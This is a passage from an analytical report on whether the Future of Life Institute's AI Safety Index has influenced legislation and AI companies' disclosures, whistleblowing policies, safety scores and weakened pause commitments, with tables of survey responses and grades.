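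The Index provides better support for disclosure and auditing laws than for laws that require approval of individual models. An agency approving models one by one would need to know how safely each performs in use, and eWeek pointed out that the scores do not certify this. In Summer 2026 the panel found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, a gap that SB 315 addresses with requirements for independent audits. The finding supports those requirements without relying on the overall grades.

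### Lawmakers, official bodies and investors

FLI included provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in the Index's grading sheets, which is the clearest documented link between the Index and legislation. There is no comparable evidence that lawmakers used the Index. A search of official records for the Index by name found no lawmaker or public body citing it. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) was the closest match, but it was written for a US Senate forum on 24 October 2023, more than a year before the Index's first edition.

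A single search leaves open whether anyone cited the Index, as evidence or in passing, in the debates on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in congressional hearings and letters, in the British and European parliaments, or at the United Nations. The question is also open for three federal proposals (the draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act), the International AI Safety Report 2026, Stanford University's AI Index 2026, and shareholder resolutions.

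The dates rule out some kinds of influence. California's legislature was debating SB 1047 in 2024, before FLI published its first edition that December, so the idea of binding rules for the most advanced AI did not come from the Index. The EU published its Code on 10 July 2025, a week before the second edition, so only the first edition could have informed it. Two editions were available when California passed SB 53, and three when Illinois passed SB 315.

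Panelists also have their own access to officials. Jessica Newman, who was on the Winter 2025 panel, contributed to the plenary meetings on the EU Code, and Bengio, a panelist in 2024, was one of the 13 experts who wrote it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Zeng serves on a United Nations advisory body on AI, and Trager regularly advises governments. Panelists may pass on findings from the Index without citing it. But officials also consult them for their own expertise, so their influence on policy is not evidence that the Index has influenced it.

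## Whether companies changed what they disclose and do

Companies tell FLI more than they did in 2024, and a few have made changes it asked for. Most of those changes also had other likely causes. Over the same period, four companies weakened one of their most important safety promises.

### Answers to the company survey

The company survey is the most direct measure of whether companies respond to the Index, because they have no other reason to fill it in.

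| Edition | Answered | Did not answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | 2 of 6 |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek | 3 of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 5 of 8 |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 5 of 9 |

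OpenAI changed the most. In 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it "decided not to support this project", while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed FLI to documents already public. OpenAI has answered every survey since. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, a few months after FLI advised it to. xAI stopped answering after three editions.

FLI has sometimes overstated the growth in company participation. In December 2025 it announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time", but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were newcomers. In July 2026 Tegmark told Axios that more than half the companies had responded, after almost no interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. He was right about the long-term rise, but the share had just fallen from 63% to 56% because FLI had added Mistral while the number of respondents stayed at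 five.

Companies may also have answered because FLI shortened the survey after the first edition. Answering can earn marks too, but that incentive looks weak. Anthropic ranked first twice without answering, and its grade for information sharing was an A- both before and after it started answering.

Some companies answered much more fully than others. Z.ai counts as a respondent in both of the last two editions, although it skipped the 16-question whistleblowing section.

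Some of the companies' survey disclosures are unflattering. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that they restrict what outside testers can publish before a model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind added that it pays its testers. In the next edition, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

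### Whistleblowing policies

Whistleblowing policies are a good test case, because FLI asked four companies in July 2025 to publish theirs in full.

OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy was not a response to the Index, whose first edition came out two months later. In May 2024 the company came under attack for making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. That July, insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied this but published its policy in October 2024.

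Anthropic is the company that the Index is most likely to have influenced. In its October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies with a private policy why they kept it private. Anthropic replied, "We expect to share more publicly in the near future" (FLI, 2025). FLI reported this promise on 2 December, and Anthropic had partly kept it by 18 December.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps FLI assess companies' whistleblowing policies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that the document Anthropic released covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The policies covering other misconduct were still private. Staff report breaches to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that executive.

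The timing suggests that the Index may have influenced Anthropic, but it also fits other explanations. In July 2025, the same month as FLI's request, AIWI had started its own campaign for companies to publish their policies, and more than 35 people and groups had signed. The campaign's text, *AI Companies*, cites both the Index's finding that most companies kept their policies private and its call for them to publish. The Index therefore gave the campaigners an argument, and it is hard to say whether the Index or the campaign had more effect on Anthropic.

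California's governor had also signed SB 53 in late September 2025. It requires developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risk and monthly updates on the investigation. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first big AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That claim is technically fair, because the parts of SB 53 that FLI cites do not require publication. But Anthropic needed a compliant reporting system anyway, and putting the document online probably took little extra effort.

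The other three companies had not published a full policy by June 2026, though Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey. Meta added that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, so Meta is more likely to be responding to that law than to FLI's request.

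The Future of Life Institute (FLI) rates each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company must reply within a week. In Summer 2026, FLI gave Anthropic an average of 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google DeepMind's private policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's public one. Panelists also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not always treated critics as their policies promised. Meta, for example, had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

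OpenAI updated its policy in January 2026, soon after Anthropic published its own. The Information suggested that the update could pressure other companies to follow. FLI hopes to encourage this kind of competition on safety, although companies can also copy each other without the Index.

### What the scores can show

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
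| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
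| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Seven companies appear in each of the last three editions. Their average score rose from 1.40 in Summer 2025 to 1.64 in Winter 2025, then fell to 1.47 in Summer 2026. Over the year, xAI lost 0.58 points, while each of the other six gained between 0.02 and 0.26.

This looks like modest progress, but a company's score can change a lot without a similar change in its conduct. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the Winter 2025 edition and then fell most of the way back, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. In that Winter edition, FLI credited DeepSeek with work on technical standards and with employees who spoke more openly about risk. But FLI had also just added its explanations of Chinese rules to the grading sheets, and Li and Zeng had joined the panel. Two other panelists left before the next edition, and Trager joined.

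A score can also rise while a company drops a good practice. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic as the only company to have tested with human participants whether its model would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic ran no such test for the model in the Winter 2025 edition, yet its score for risk assessment rose from 2.5 to 3.18. Panelists may have seen enough improvement elsewhere to outweigh this, but readers could not tell from the score alone that Anthropic had not repeated the test.

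Events outside the Index also affect the scores. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from a B to a C- in Winter 2025. FLI linked that edition's lower grades there largely to recent incidents involving ChatGPT, but it had also replaced two of the safety tests, so the fall does not measure how much OpenAI's products had changed since the previous edition five months earlier.

### The weakened pause commitments

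All six companies in the first edition had pledged at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks that included conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risks. The panel found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

Anthropic made the change that drew the most criticism. It had previously committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. Kim (2026), in *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*, dates the new version to 24 February 2026 and reports that it separates what Anthropic can achieve alone from what requires industry-wide action. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* lists the company's new commitments as regular risk reports,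 review by outside experts and a public safety roadmap.

OpenAI's updated safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The panel said that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked.

A serious argument for these changes is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which could leave everyone less safe. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. But if every company waits for the others to stop, none will, and a promise to pause is most useful when competition is fierce, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on.

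Russell went further in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The panel's findings support a narrower claim, that companies have allowed themselves to apply weaker safeguards if their rivals do.

The Index did not deter Anthropic from weakening its commitment less than three months after the Winter 2025 edition ranked it first in every domain. FLI may also have reduced the effect of such a retreat on a company's grade by dropping its 2024 indicator on "conditional pauses" when it adopted SaferAI's four broader indicators for safety frameworks. Panelists could still consider broken promises, and did so in their comments, but no indicator was devoted to them. FLI has since asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes.

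### Other possible causes

FLI's requests are a better test of influence than the scores. This table shows where some of the requests stood in June 2026 and lists other pressures on the companies to do what FLI asked.

| Request | Edition | Position in June 2026 | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish its full whistleblowing policy | Summer 2025 | Published in part | AIWI's campaign, SB 53 |
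| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: do the same | Summer 2025 | Not published in full | AIWI's campaign, SB 53 |
| xAI: improve its draft safety framework | Summer 2025 | Published a fuller version, but with no clear decision-maker | Seoul pledge, EU Code of Practice |
| Z.ai: publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul | Summer 2025 | Not published | Seoul pledge |
| All companies: publish a concrete plan for controlling AI as capable as humans or more so | Summer 2025 | No credible plan, according to the panel | None in the leading governance frameworks |
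| Anthropic: set measurable danger thresholds | Winter 2025 | FLI repeated the request | EU Code of Practice |
| Meta: answer the survey | Winter 2025 | Answered | New leadership |

Companies did the easier things on this list. Meta's survey response is the clearest case of a company doing what FLI asked soon after the request, with no law requiring it. But it is a change in how Meta deals with FLI, and panelists noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. The harder requests, for measurable thresholds and a plan for keeping control, had led to little change.

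Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Index's first edition, and Meta and xAI had published theirs by Winter 2025. All five had signed the Seoul pledge. The pledge alone did not ensure publication, since Z.ai had also signed and still had no published framework two years later.

Lawsuits probably influence how companies handle current harms more than grades do. When FLI advised OpenAI in Winter 2025 to do more to prevent suicides and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims, the family of Adam Raine was already suing the company over his death. Meta has faced a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

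Tegmark nevertheless told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is plausible, because someone has to find out what the company does to answer a question about whistleblowing or the internal use of new models, and staff who want a better policy get a chance to argue for one. But the Axios story names no company or decision, and Tegmark has an interest in the project's success. The closest thing to evidence for his claim is Anthropic's promise to publish its whistleblowing policy, which the company made in reply to a survey question, though it may have decided to publish before FLI asked.

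In at least one case, a company dropped a practice that the index had praised. In July 2025 FLI praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' data. The next month Anthropic switched to using conversations for training by default, and it lost marks for this in the following edition.

### Evidence from other ratings

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index began a year before FLI's Index. Its average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, but companies then became less transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A rating can therefore coincide with a quick improvement that does not last. FLI's grades for information sharing also fell between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 for six of the eight companies in both editions.

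Research on other industries is more encouraging. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by the management scholars Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, studied several hundred American companies that an independent agency rated on environmental performance. The agency had expanded its coverage, so some companies received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. Companies with poor ratings later improved more on toxic emissions than the others did, especially where improvement was cheap or the likely benefits were large.

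Nobody can run the same comparison on the AI Safety Index. It covers most of the leading developers, which leaves no similar group of ungraded companies, and AI safety has no agreed measure of results comparable to tons of emissions. The two companies with the lowest scores in 2024 have also moved in opposite directions since then, with Meta doubling its score and xAI falling below its 2024 score.
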